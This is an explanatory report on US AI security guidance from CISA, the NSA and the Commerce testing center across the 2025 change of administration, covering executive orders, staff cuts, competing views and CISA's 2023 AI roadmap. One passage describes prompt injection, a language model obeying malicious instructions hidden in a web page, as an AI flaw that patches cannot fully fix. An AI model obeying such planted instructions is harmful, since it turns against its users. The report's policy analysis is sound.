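# US government AI security guidance before and after the 2025 change of administration

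## US agencies, AI security guidance and the 2025 transition

AI security guidance is advice that government agencies publish on how to build, buy, run and defend AI systems, and on how to protect other systems from attackers who use AI. The three most important US bodies here are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and a testing center in the Commerce Department. Much of the early guidance dates from 2023 and 2024, under President Biden, whose Executive Order 14110 gave several agencies AI security tasks with deadlines. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and CISA then lost about a third of its staff, but agencies have continued to publish new guidance. People disagree about how much of the earlier effort survived, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing which parts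 of that effort depended on the order.

### The agencies

CISA is the US civilian cyber defense agency and part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Congress created it in its present form from an older DHS directorate in November 2018. Federal law lists fourteen responsibilities for its director, several of which relate to guidance. The director coordinates with outside bodies, "including international entities", provides education and training beyond the federal government, and gives the owners of critical infrastructure expert help "upon request". Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, banking and hospitals, whose failure would harm the country; private companies run most of it. None of the fourteen responsibilities mentions AI. CISA based its AI work on its general mandate, which already covered securing software, and wrote in a Q&A about its AI plans that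 "AI systems are a type of software system".

The NSA, an intelligence agency that also protects military and intelligence networks, has an AI Security Center. The agency's outgoing director, General Paul Nakasone, announced the center on September 28, 2023, according to AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). That was a month before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, so the order did not create the center. The center serves operators of national security systems and companies that supply the military, a narrower group than CISA serves. The U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* described its purpose as developing best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks with industry, laboratories and "select foreign partners". The center's web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, defines its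 subject as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing".

The new name on that page fits a September 29, 2026 order in which Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that agencies must now write "SI" in official communications.

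The Commerce Department's AI center began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to a note added to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It mainly does testing, making voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluating their models for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists security guidelines, help with voluntary industry standards and assessments of foreign models among the center's tasks.

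The center's place in government may be shifting. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials into the White House after coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The center was still producing guidance six weeks later, when it asked for public comment on the draft behind NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a model gives its user.

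### Joint guidance

Much of the advice is joint guidance issued by several agencies, often from several countries. Typically one agency leads the drafting and the others co-sign by adding their names and seals.

The number of documents bearing an agency's seal is a poor measure of how much that agency wrote. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, a 2026 guide to AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, is an example. On April 30, NSA (2026) announced that it "joins" the Australian cyber agency and others in releasing the guide. The next day, CISA (2026) announced the same guide with its own name first, "along with" the Australian agency, the NSA and the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Anyone who saw only CISA's notice could take the guide for CISA's work.

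Joint guidance is voluntary, but its recommendations can become binding when a regulator copies them into a rule or a government buyer writes them into a contract. After the agentic AI guide came out, the law firm Crowell & Moring told organizations in a client alert, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), to expect "increasing compliance expectations" and to keep defensible records of how they had reduced their risks. The firm named procurement requirements, standards projects and foreign law as the sources of pressure, not the guide itself.

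### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. Section 4.3 contains its instructions on critical infrastructure and cyber defense, most of them addressed to the Secretary of Homeland Security (Federal Register, 2023). The part on critical infrastructure mentions CISA's director only as a coordinator of the risk assessments. In practice, CISA took on most of the department's share and counted the assessments, the guidelines and the trials of AI for cyber defense among its own responsibilities under the order.

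The order set most deadlines as a number of days from signing. Converted to calendar dates, the main tasks were these:

| Task | Who had to act | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of using AI in each critical infrastructure sector | Regulators and the agencies responsible for each sector, coordinating with CISA | January 28, 2024, then at least yearly |
| Work NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners | Secretary of Homeland Security | April 27, 2024 |
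| Move toward making those guidelines mandatory, in whole or part | The president's national security adviser and budget director, with the regulators | 240 days after the guidelines |
| Set up an AI Safety and Security Board of outside and government experts | Secretary of Homeland Security | None given |
| Run a trial of AI for finding and fixing flaws in government systems | Secretary of Defense for national security systems, Secretary of Homeland Security for the rest | April 27, 2024, with a report by July 26, 2024 |
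| Plan how to encourage other countries to adopt the guidelines | Secretary of Homeland Security, with the Secretary of State | July 26, 2024, with a report on cross-border risks 180 days after the plan |

For the sector assessments, agencies had to consider how the use of AI might leave infrastructure more open to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and how to reduce those weaknesses. The trials instead used AI (the order mentions large language models) for defense.

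Biden's executive order made the move from guidelines to mandatory rules a separate task with its own deadline, which shows that its drafters understood guidelines aren't binding. Section 4.2 included a mandatory measure from the start, telling the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. DHS also had many responsibilities besides infrastructure. CISA's *DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) mentions theft of AI-related intellectual property, weapons of mass destruction and the recruitment of skilled workers.

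### What revocation did in law

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. A president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it the same way.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which rescinds 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda in one list. Executive Order 14110 takes up one line, between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and another on sanctions concerning the West Bank. The opening statement of purpose criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy but does not mention AI.

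After the order was revoked on January 20, 2025, DHS and CISA no longer had a presidential instruction to carry out its tasks. Most of the tasks with deadlines had already come due, so the revocation affected those that recurred or still lay ahead. If agencies had used all the time the order allowed, the DHS report on cross-border risks was due on January 22 and the second annual round of sector assessments on January 28. The effort to make the guidelines mandatory had barely had time to begin. If DHS finished the guidelines on time, the deadline for that effort fell in late December 2024, about four weeks before the revocation.

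Agencies' finished reports stayed in place, because withdrawing an instruction does not withdraw the work already done under it. In section 3(b) of Executive Order 14148, Trump told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything done under the 78 revoked items and to "rescind, replace, or amend" it as appropriate. There would have been nothing to review if revocation had already cancelled that work.

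A second review, specific to AI, followed three days later in Executive Order 14179. Its opening section describes it as an order that "revokes certain existing AI policies", and it is easy to credit it with ending Executive Order 14110. Its operative sections revoke nothing. As the Federal Register (2025) text sets out, the procedure has three steps:

1. The president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser review all actions that agencies took "pursuant to" Executive Order 14110.
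2. With the agencies concerned, they pick out any that "are or may be inconsistent with" the new policy, or that stand in its way. The policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.
3. The heads of the agencies then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

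Earlier work stood unless somebody objected to it. Trump singled out only two documents for revision, the White House budget office memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18. He set no end date for the wider review and did not require anyone to publish its results. Security advice is hard to portray as an obstacle to a policy that has national security among its aims, although the phrase "may be inconsistent" gave the reviewers broad discretion.

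It is also unclear how much of CISA's output they covered. CISA had issued its 2023 AI roadmap "in alignment with" Executive Order 14110 and described it as a mix of actions the order required and additional actions the agency was leading. The tasks in section 4.3 of the order did not include joint guidance with allies.

Neither Biden's Executive Order 14110 nor Trump's Executive Orders 14148 and 14179 changed CISA's statutory powers. All three contain the same clause preserving "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". On January 21, 2025, CISA could still lawfully publish AI security guidance, advise a water company on its use of AI or work on a document with the British, but a presidential order no longer required its AI work. Similarly, Biden's order had required the AI Safety and Security Board, but the secretary of homeland security still had the power to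 create advisory committees under the Homeland Security Act of 2002.

Executive Order 14179 also asked for an action plan within 180 days, which became the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Trump built on the order that December, citing it at the start of the Federal Register's *Executive Order No. 14365. Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### Four kinds of continuity

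US government work on AI security guidance consisted of several independent efforts, so some could continue after the 2025 change of administration while others stopped.

- Legal authority covers what an agency may do and what it must do. CISA's powers under statute carried on, while its duties under Executive Order 14110 ended.
- Documents last until someone withdraws them. They also age, and a guide can stay online for years with nobody assigned to revise it.
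- Capacity means people and money. The U.S. Code obliges the Secretary of Homeland Security to provide CISA with "a staff of analysts" but does not fix their number. CISA could lose a third of its workforce without losing any of its powers.
- Working relationships are the channels through which agencies, allies and companies draft advice and share warnings. Some are older than the order: CISA formed an AI working group with the information technology industry in March 2023. Others outlived a change of name. The Commerce center's testing taskforce, begun under the AI Safety Institute, had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST.

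Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about another. A new guide with CISA's seal shows that CISA's partners still want its name there and that somebody at CISA read the text, but not that CISA has the staff to write the next one. An old guide that is still online may or may not have a team maintaining it. Even a deep staff cut does not show which work the remaining people dropped.

### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

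- November 14, 2023: CISA publishes its AI roadmap.
- November 27, 2023: NSA, CISA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and partners release *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*.
- April 15, 2024: NSA releases the joint guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely*.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148.
- January 23, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179.
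- May 22, 2025: NSA releases joint guidance on securing the data used to train and run AI systems.
- June 2025: the US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- July 23, 2025: the Trump administration publishes the AI Action Plan.
- December 3, 2025: NSA, CISA, the Australian cyber agency and others release principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.
- May 1, 2026: CISA announces the agentic AI guide with five other agencies.
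- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security.
- June 22, 2026: the heads of the cyber agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand call for swift action on AI-driven threats in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).
- July 2026: the government launches Gold Eagle, a Treasury-managed clearinghouse for software flaws that AI has discovered.
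- September 8, 2026: NSA, the FBI and CISA warn that Chinese companies are copying US models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's output.
- September 29, 2026: Trump orders agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".
- October 12, 2026: Reuters relays the report that three senior CAISSI officials will move to the White House.
- November 24, 2026: CAISSI requests comment on its draft about evaluating uplift, NIST announces.

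## Three views of what happened to the work

People give three main accounts of what happened to the government's AI security work after January 2025. Several former officials, Democratic senators and people in industry believe that cuts at CISA severely weakened the work. The Trump administration says the work continued with better priorities. Others think it moved from CISA to the Treasury, the NSA, the White House or industry, and they disagree about whether that is good. Most of these people were talking about CISA as a whole or about hacking with AI, and few mentioned written guidance, so applying their arguments to guidance takes some inference.

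### The cuts hollowed out the work

On this view, CISA could keep publishing guides even if it lost the people who make them useful. Those people know which companies will struggle with the advice, answer their questions and learn from them what the next guide should cover.

Some people who hold this view used to run the work. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (May 2026), Suzanne Spaulding, who led the DHS office that became CISA, objected that the agency shouldn't "sit back and wait to be given marching orders" and said it should help write the government's plan for AI-driven attacks. Michael Daniel, the White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, said CISA would normally tell policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding, but that it lacked "the bench strength" to do so. Almost a year earlier, in Axios' *Top U.S. cyber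 agency keeps shrinking under Trump 2.0* (2025), Daniel had said that some infrastructure operators had heard nothing from the agency for months and that CISA was unlikely to replace the regional staff who had left.

Jen Easterly, CISA's director under Biden, called for the agency to work with AI labs, cloud providers, software vendors, infrastructure operators and foreign partners to "urgently find and fix the most consequential vulnerabilities". That work requires people with contacts in all of those groups. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, accused the administration of "starving CISA of personnel, resources and leadership".

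One unnamed industry source told Axios that many of CISA's remaining employees, including Acting Director Nick Andersen, were experienced, but that companies now found it harder to know whom to give information about attackers. The source added that employees no longer seemed free to work with industry as they once had. Another unnamed industry source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game".

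Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, argued in a June 2026 letter to Andersen that if the main loss is relationships, new hiring will not quickly repair it. *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, reproduces the letter. Warner called the experience and trusted relationships of career staff "irreplaceable assets" and said the new hiring was welcome but appeared insufficient. He also asked how many requests for help CISA had received from state and local authorities since January 2023, how many it had fulfilled, and how long it took on average to respond. Those figures would be a better test of the hollowing-out view than any official's impression.

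In IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026), Lisa Perdelwitz, an adviser at the security research firm, doubted that CISA had the capacity to make the programs it was given by Trump's June 2026 order "operationally effective rather than simply administratively complete". An agency can meet its deadlines and still fail that test. But the view is hard to disprove, because its holders can dismiss any new document as paperwork. They need evidence about what happened after publication, such as whether operators used the advice and got help when they asked.

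Most of the named critics are Democrats or served Democratic presidents, but others share their concern. Rob Joyce, a former head of the NSA's cybersecurity division, shared a panel with CISA's spokesperson at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. "I don't care how you slice it, we've lost capability," Joyce said, according to Defense One's *Are CISA cuts making America safer?* (2025). At a House hearing in January 2026, lawmakers of both parties expressed concern about the turmoil at CISA, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

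### The work continued with better priorities

Administration officials defend two separate changes: a narrower CISA, and a way of dealing with AI companies that avoids regulation.

Andersen argued for a narrower CISA in autumn 2025, a month after joining the agency to run its Cybersecurity Division. He said the government had for years responded to each new problem by giving it to CISA, which was "unfair to CISA as an agency". MeriTalk reported that he wanted to put even good ideas aside until the agency had shown "some mastery over core competencies". His list of core work included protecting civilian federal networks, coordinating the security of critical infrastructure, responding quickly to incidents and persuading manufacturers to build secure products.

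The last item, secure by design, is the principle that makers, not customers, should be responsible for making products secure. CISA launched its Secure by Design initiative in April 2023, under Biden, so Andersen was keeping one of the previous leadership's best-known policies, which supports the claim of continuity. But the two officials who had run the initiative were among the departures described in Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office* (2025), so critics can cite the same policy as an example of hollowing out.

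Madhu Gottumukkala, Andersen's predecessor as acting director, told the January 2026 hearing that "capability is measured by outcomes, not head count". That is a fair standard, but the figures he then gave were mostly counts of activity. He said that in 2025 CISA had helped more than 4,000 victims of cyberattacks and published more than 1,600 security products. The number of products doesn't show whether reading them made anyone safer.

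Gottumukkala also told the committee, "we have the staff that we need." The administration has since given up that position. In late June 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said CISA was "about half-staffed from what we need to be", and in September Andersen told reporters that staffing up was important, according to Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*. Officials can still argue that CISA now has the right priorities, but they have conceded much of the critics' point about capacity.

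The case against regulation comes mainly from Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who heads the White House office that coordinates cyber policy. In March 2026 he said he wanted security to be "a fundamental piece of the ability to scale" new technology, not a barrier to it, Cybersecurity Dive reported. At Black Hat that August, he argued that rules for AI would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished writing them, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). He said the country needed a "flexible, adaptable structure that enables information sharing between industry and government". Companies often see an attack before the government does, so a good channel for sharing that information could be more useful than a rule written the year before.

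This is a serious argument about regulation, but it explains less about guidance, because the joint guidance of the Biden years was voluntary too. However, if AI changes too fast for rules, it may also change too fast for a guide that six agencies have to approve.

A section of the White House's June 2026 order states that it does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models, language that Trump's adviser David Sacks had pushed for, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). In February 2026, Cairncross said his office was developing an AI security policy framework, according to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026), which gave no completion date.

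Andersen rejects the suggestion that any of this leaves CISA out. "You'll see us all over that executive order," he told a conference in June. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he expected CISA to have a part in each area of the government's AI security work: helping developers secure their models, using AI to defend networks, and advising businesses and states on how to govern their use of AI. In August he praised Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse, for bringing together AI-assisted reporting of software flaws. The White House presents infrastructure security as a shared effort in the title of *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026). If so, a smaller role for one agency need not mean less work overall.

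### How effective was CISA before 2025?

The administration's case is stronger if CISA was struggling before the cuts, and some people outside the administration think it was. Joyce lamented the lost capability but said "we weren't everything we needed to be before that loss". Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber, said in June 2025 that national cyber defense "could use a reboot driven by AI" and that under Biden there "wasn't a way to really measure" how well critical infrastructure would withstand attacks by other states (Livesay, 2025, *Former NSC cyber official Neuberger sees opportunity for AI-driven ‘reboot’*).

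Republicans complain instead that CISA overstepped its role. In 2020 the agency helped state and local officials alert social media companies to false claims about the election and Covid-19, and Republicans accused it of censorship. Project 2025, a conservative plan for a Republican administration, proposed limiting CISA to protecting government networks and coordinating infrastructure security, and moving it to the Transportation Department, according to SecurityWeek. Andersen's list of core duties is close to those proposed limits, but CISA has stayed in DHS.

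The dispute over social media posts has little bearing on whether CISA gave good advice on securing AI systems. Neuberger's point is more relevant. Without a measure of resilience from before 2025, the administration can't show that CISA was failing, and the critics can't show that the country has become less resilient since. That helps explain why both sides argue about staff numbers, publications and complaints instead.

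### The work moved to other hands

James Lewis, a former US cyber diplomat now at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told Axios in May 2026 that a secondary role for CISA was "probably the best that we can expect now". He sounded resigned to the change rather than in favor of it.

Horizon, an organization that places technical and policy experts in government, describes the move without judging it. Its *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, from June 2026, puts the White House at the center of the work. The Treasury, which had very little to do with AI policy six months earlier, leads the clearinghouse, and the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough for the government to request early access. Horizon also lists substantial jobs for CISA, including issuing binding security directives to civilian agencies, so some of the work has stayed there. It expects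 the division of labor to change again.

Other observers have misgivings. Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams noted in CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that DHS, the Defense Department and Cairncross's office have only consulting roles in the clearinghouse, although they hold much of the government's cyber expertise. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and infrastructure organizations. Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in it. Experts later told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could stumble in working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

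Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, wants to move the work to the National Cyber Director and concentrate it there, not in the Treasury. In *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (2026), he proposed that Congress give the director "lead responsibility" for the response to emerging cyber risks. His model is the US trade representative, whose office Congress strengthened over the 1960s and 1970s until it had primary responsibility for trade policy. Frazier is concerned that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, rather than National Cyber Director Cairncross, reportedly drove the government's response to the new AI models, and that influence in the White House depends too much on personal relationships.

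The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, an industry-led nonprofit that launched in February 2026, makes the clearest case for a larger private role. Its nine founders are three financial companies (AIG, JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard), two telecommunications companies (AT&T and Lumen Technologies) and four energy companies (Xcel Energy, Southern Company, Consolidated Edison and Berkshire Hathaway Energy). The alliance's chairman, Ben Flatgard of JPMorgan Chase, bases his argument on the fact that private companies run most US infrastructure. "We can't outsource that responsibility," he said in an interview that Utility Dive published.

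The federal cutbacks were only part of the reason for founding the alliance, which grew out of an older working group of energy, finance and telecommunications companies. Those companies had become good at planning within their own sectors but had no plan for a crisis that hit several at once. The alliance intends to map how the sectors depend on one another and to work out who would make the key decisions in a national emergency. It also plans to help the government counter hostile hackers, partly by sharing more information, and to advise on laws and regulations. None of these plans is specific to AI. A cross-sector crisis plan could help with an AI-driven attack, but it wouldn't replace technical advice on securing a model.

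The alliance is working with CISA to extend the agency's incident-response playbooks across sectors. "We need the government's help to be successful," Flatgard said. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official who welcomes more organizing by industry, warned that groups like this lack the government's intelligence and the antitrust protection that companies once had in their joint meetings with officials. Errol Weiss of the Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing center, cautioned the alliance against duplicating or bypassing existing ISACs. The information technology sector's ISAC raises a related objection to the government's planned AI-ISAC.

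Other companies have organized too. The Center for Cross-Sector Coordination, another industry-driven nonprofit, launched in April 2026 and described itself as a "trusted partner to government", according to HSToday's *Amid Rising Cyber and Physical Threats, Center for Cross-Sector Coordination Launches* (2026). In May, eight telecommunications companies announced their own ISAC, MeriTalk reported.

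Some people want CISA to do more of the work. In August, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described a report that called for the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency.

### What each view predicts

The three views overlap. The Treasury could take over a task because CISA has lost the staff to do it, and Andersen could still praise the new arrangement as better. A new guide with CISA's seal is consistent with all three views.

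On allies, the critics cite the administration's closure of offices that managed CISA's foreign partnerships. Cairncross talks about persuading other countries to adopt a "clean U.S. tech stack", meaning American technology in place of Chinese. People who think the work has moved say little about allies, and the table's prediction for their view is the most speculative. All the predictions are inferences from the arguments, not forecasts by the people who hold these views.

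| | Hollowed out | Continued with better priorities | Moved to other hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance output | Documents keep appearing, but CISA drafts fewer and gives less help in using them | CISA publishes steadily on its core duties | Total output holds up, with the NSA, the White House or industry leading more of it |
| CISA's capacity | Stays weak even after new hiring, because experience and contacts take years to rebuild | Becomes adequate for a narrower mission as CISA fills priority jobs | CISA plays a supporting role whether or not it recovers |
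| Information sharing | Companies share less with CISA because they don't know whom to contact | Voluntary sharing grows through Gold Eagle and a working AI-ISAC | Companies share mainly through the Treasury, existing ISACs or their own coalitions |
| Allied coordination | CISA's name stays on joint documents while its working contacts thin out | Joint work continues, with more promotion of secure American technology | Allies deal more with the NSA or the White House |

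## What became of CISA's 2023 AI roadmap

CISA's AI roadmap covered 2023 and 2024, so it ran out about three weeks before Trump took office. The agency appears to have archived it in April 2025. By then CISA had, by its own account, finished all the one-off work that Executive Order 14110 required of it. The longer-term promises that CISA added on its own initiative are harder to trace. The agency doesn't seem to have written another AI plan. The roadmap is best described as left to expire, rather than abandoned or completed.

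### What CISA promised

In the roadmap, CISA (2023) listed 24 objectives under five "lines of effort", each with a measure of success.

| Line of effort | Main promises | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use AI responsibly in CISA's own work | Oversee the agency's use of AI, keep an inventory of uses, try AI for finding flaws in government systems | More responsible uses of AI tools across CISA |
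| 2. Assure AI systems | Assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, publish guidance on buying, building and running AI, bring AI into existing software security programs | More adherence to CISA's guidance |
| 3. Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI | Start a group called JCDC.AI with AI companies, run exercises, publish material on new threats | Number of publications and engagements |
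| 4. Work with other agencies, allies and the public | Contribute to federal AI policy, write and co-sign guidance with partners | Share of AI guidance and policy documents developed with partners |
| 5. Expand AI expertise in the workforce | Recruit people who know AI, train existing employees | More AI expertise at CISA |

CISA gave no baseline figures or targets. It called its approach to measurement "notional", said its annual operating plans would define more specific measures, and acknowledged that measuring effectiveness was "challenging".

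Only the second measure depends on what people outside CISA did with its advice. The third goes up whenever CISA publishes something, useful or not. CISA could reach 100 percent on the fourth by co-signing other agencies' AI guidance and writing none of its own, which is close to what its critics fear. Even perfect scores on the four measures other than the second would be little evidence that AI systems had become harder to attack.

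### AI in CISA's own work

An inventory that CISA updated on December 16, 2024 lists seven active uses of AI. One tool looks for signs of intruders in federal agencies' network traffic, another helps analysts work out what a piece of malicious software does, and a chatbot called CISAChat searches and summarizes internal documents. Only three of the seven were in routine operation. CISAChat was at the implementation stage, and the other three were at "initiation".

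The total doesn't show whether uses of AI had increased, because CISA had merged some earlier entries and stopped counting others after the White House budget office changed the definition of a reportable use. The new definition came from M-24-10, one of the two memoranda that Trump ordered revised in January 2025.

The evidence on whether the uses were responsible is stronger, but unfavorable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had examined one of the seven tools, which finds personal information in threat reports so that analysts can remove it. GAO found that DHS had fully implemented four of eleven key practices for managing the tool. In a 2025 letter, GAO still recommended that DHS improve its oversight of AI used for cybersecurity.

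CISA did complete the trial of AI for finding software flaws. According to CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, the agency ran it from late 2023 to early 2024 to find out whether products that used AI, including large language models, detected flaws better than products that didn't. The team tested the tools in security assessments of federal partners' networks and in a controlled environment.

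CISA concluded that AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools. Analysts sometimes spent a lot of time learning a new product and gained almost nothing from it, and some tools behaved unpredictably in ways that were hard to troubleshoot. CISA gave its report to DHS, which was to deliver it to the White House on July 26, 2024, the order's deadline.

CISA said the trial met its "final non-recurring requirement" under the order. If that is right, the agency had finished all its one-off tasks under the order almost six months before Trump revoked it. This is the best evidence that the roadmap was completed, although it covers only the part of the roadmap that came from the order.

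The findings dated quickly because the trial covered only products available by the end of 2023. In July 2026, *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* (Tarre, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team was running Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on federal source code. The model had already found multiple vulnerabilities. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA got full access to the model only in June and still lacked clear guidance from the White House.

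The roadmap had promised to explore this same use of AI, so that aim lasted longer than the roadmap itself. But the roadmap may not have influenced the 2026 project, since a cyber agency would likely be interested in a model that finds flaws this well even without a three-year-old plan.

### Sector risk assessments and guidelines

The main recurring duty was the yearly assessment of AI risks in each critical infrastructure sector, which CISA coordinated.

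GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that none of the 17 first-round assessments, which covered 16 sectors and one subsector, fully addressed all six activities that GAO regards as the foundation of a sound risk assessment. The agencies had submitted their assessments as required. Every assessment identified uses of AI, such as monitoring physical and digital surveillance, but most did not fully identify the risks.

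None of the assessments combined how much harm an event would do with how likely it was. An agency that hasn't done this can't rank its risks, so it has no good way to decide which to spend money on first. GAO found that no agency had fully matched its protective measures to its risks, for the same reason.

The agencies pointed out that they had been given only 90 days. GAO thought DHS's instructions were a key part of the problem because they left out some of the six activities. DHS and CISA issued new guidance and a better template in August 2024, which closed some of the gaps. CISA officials planned another update that November, in time for the second round of assessments in January 2025.

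As of February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation to fix the guidance as open. DHS expected to finish the correction on March 31, 2027, more than two years after CISA's planned date of November 2024. GAO did not record in that update whether the agencies had carried out the second round.

This part of the work had stalled, but DHS had not dropped it. DHS told GAO that a March 2025 order on state and local preparedness had led it to pause National Security Memorandum 22, Biden's 2024 policy on protecting critical infrastructure, while the government reviewed its infrastructure policy. DHS did not attribute the delay to the revocation of Executive Order 14110. It expected final guidance from the review in June 2026 and said it would then need more time for planning.

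The assessments were weak under Biden, when CISA had its full staff and a presidential order behind it, so the new administration can argue that the earlier effort was less impressive than its deadlines suggested. Critics of the new administration can answer that GAO had identified the remaining gaps, and DHS had agreed to close them, before it paused the wider policy.

The other large product was a set of safety and security guidelines for critical infrastructure owners. DHS wrote them with only the flawed first round of assessments to draw on, and published them at the end of April 2024, about when the order required.

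### AI flaws, performance goals and secure by design

CISA also promised to bring AI into programs that it and NIST already ran for ordinary software. Companies knew these programs and had staff who dealt with them, so this was probably the most practical part of the roadmap, though its outcome is the least clear.

One of CISA's promises was to take an AI flaw through coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a test. In this process, the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and waits for a fix before going public. CISA also wanted to add suitable AI flaws to the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public catalog of known software flaws.

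AI weaknesses don't fit this system well. An ordinary software flaw affects particular versions of a program, and the maker can usually fix it with a patch. But when a language model follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page, the developer may only be able to make the attack less likely to work. A test case would have shown which AI weaknesses the disclosure process could handle. CISA's lists of AI publications include no report on such a test, though the agency could have run one without publishing the result.

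CISA helps to manage the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, but the clearinghouse does not fulfill this promise. The roadmap's promise was about flaws in AI systems, whoever finds them, while Gold Eagle handles flaws in any software, such as a web browser or a hospital's billing system.

In September 2026, CISA published a plan to improve the data in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, the general system for listing and numbering publicly known flaws. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reports that experts were skeptical because the plan did not deal with software identifiers and CISA had not released baseline figures for judging progress. Identifiers matter for AI as well, because a company can't check whether it uses a flawed model if the CVE entry doesn't identify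 the model clearly.

CISA also promised to add its advice on using AI securely to the Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a list of basic protections that it recommends to infrastructure companies of every size. The agency's rewritten AI web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, links to the goals under the heading "Improving AI Resilience", but the accompanying description does not mention AI. The goals' general advice on subjects such as passwords and backups does help protect AI systems, but it is unclear from the page whether CISA added the AI guidance it had promised.

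In the roadmap, CISA promised to make AI security part of its Secure by Design program and to develop "a research pipeline" on protecting AI systems. Some of the best-known material on this subject came too early to result from the roadmap. CISA published its essay arguing that AI is "no exception" to secure design in August 2023, three months before the roadmap. It released *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with the UK and other partners only thirteen days after the roadmap, so the agencies must have done most of the drafting beforehand.

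CISA made more visible progress on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The roadmap promised "strategic guidance" on red teaming AI, and CISA later published an article explaining how AI red teaming fits into established methods of testing software. The article is useful, but it is a smaller contribution than the guidance CISA had planned.

After January 2025 the program lost the two officials who had run it, but the rewritten AI page still links to Secure by Design and to the 2023 essay. It is unclear whether anyone at CISA still works on the AI side of the program. The research pipeline would be a good place to check because, unlike an essay on a website, it needs people to run it.

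### JCDC.AI and the playbook

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is CISA's forum for planning cyber defense with companies and other governments. JCDC.AI was to be its AI branch, which CISA described in its Q&A about the roadmap as a team of experts from AI companies, government and critical infrastructure organizations. The team would meet regularly, take part in exercises and comment on a draft plan for AI incidents. CISA hoped the meetings would build "an operational community" that could go on to other projects.

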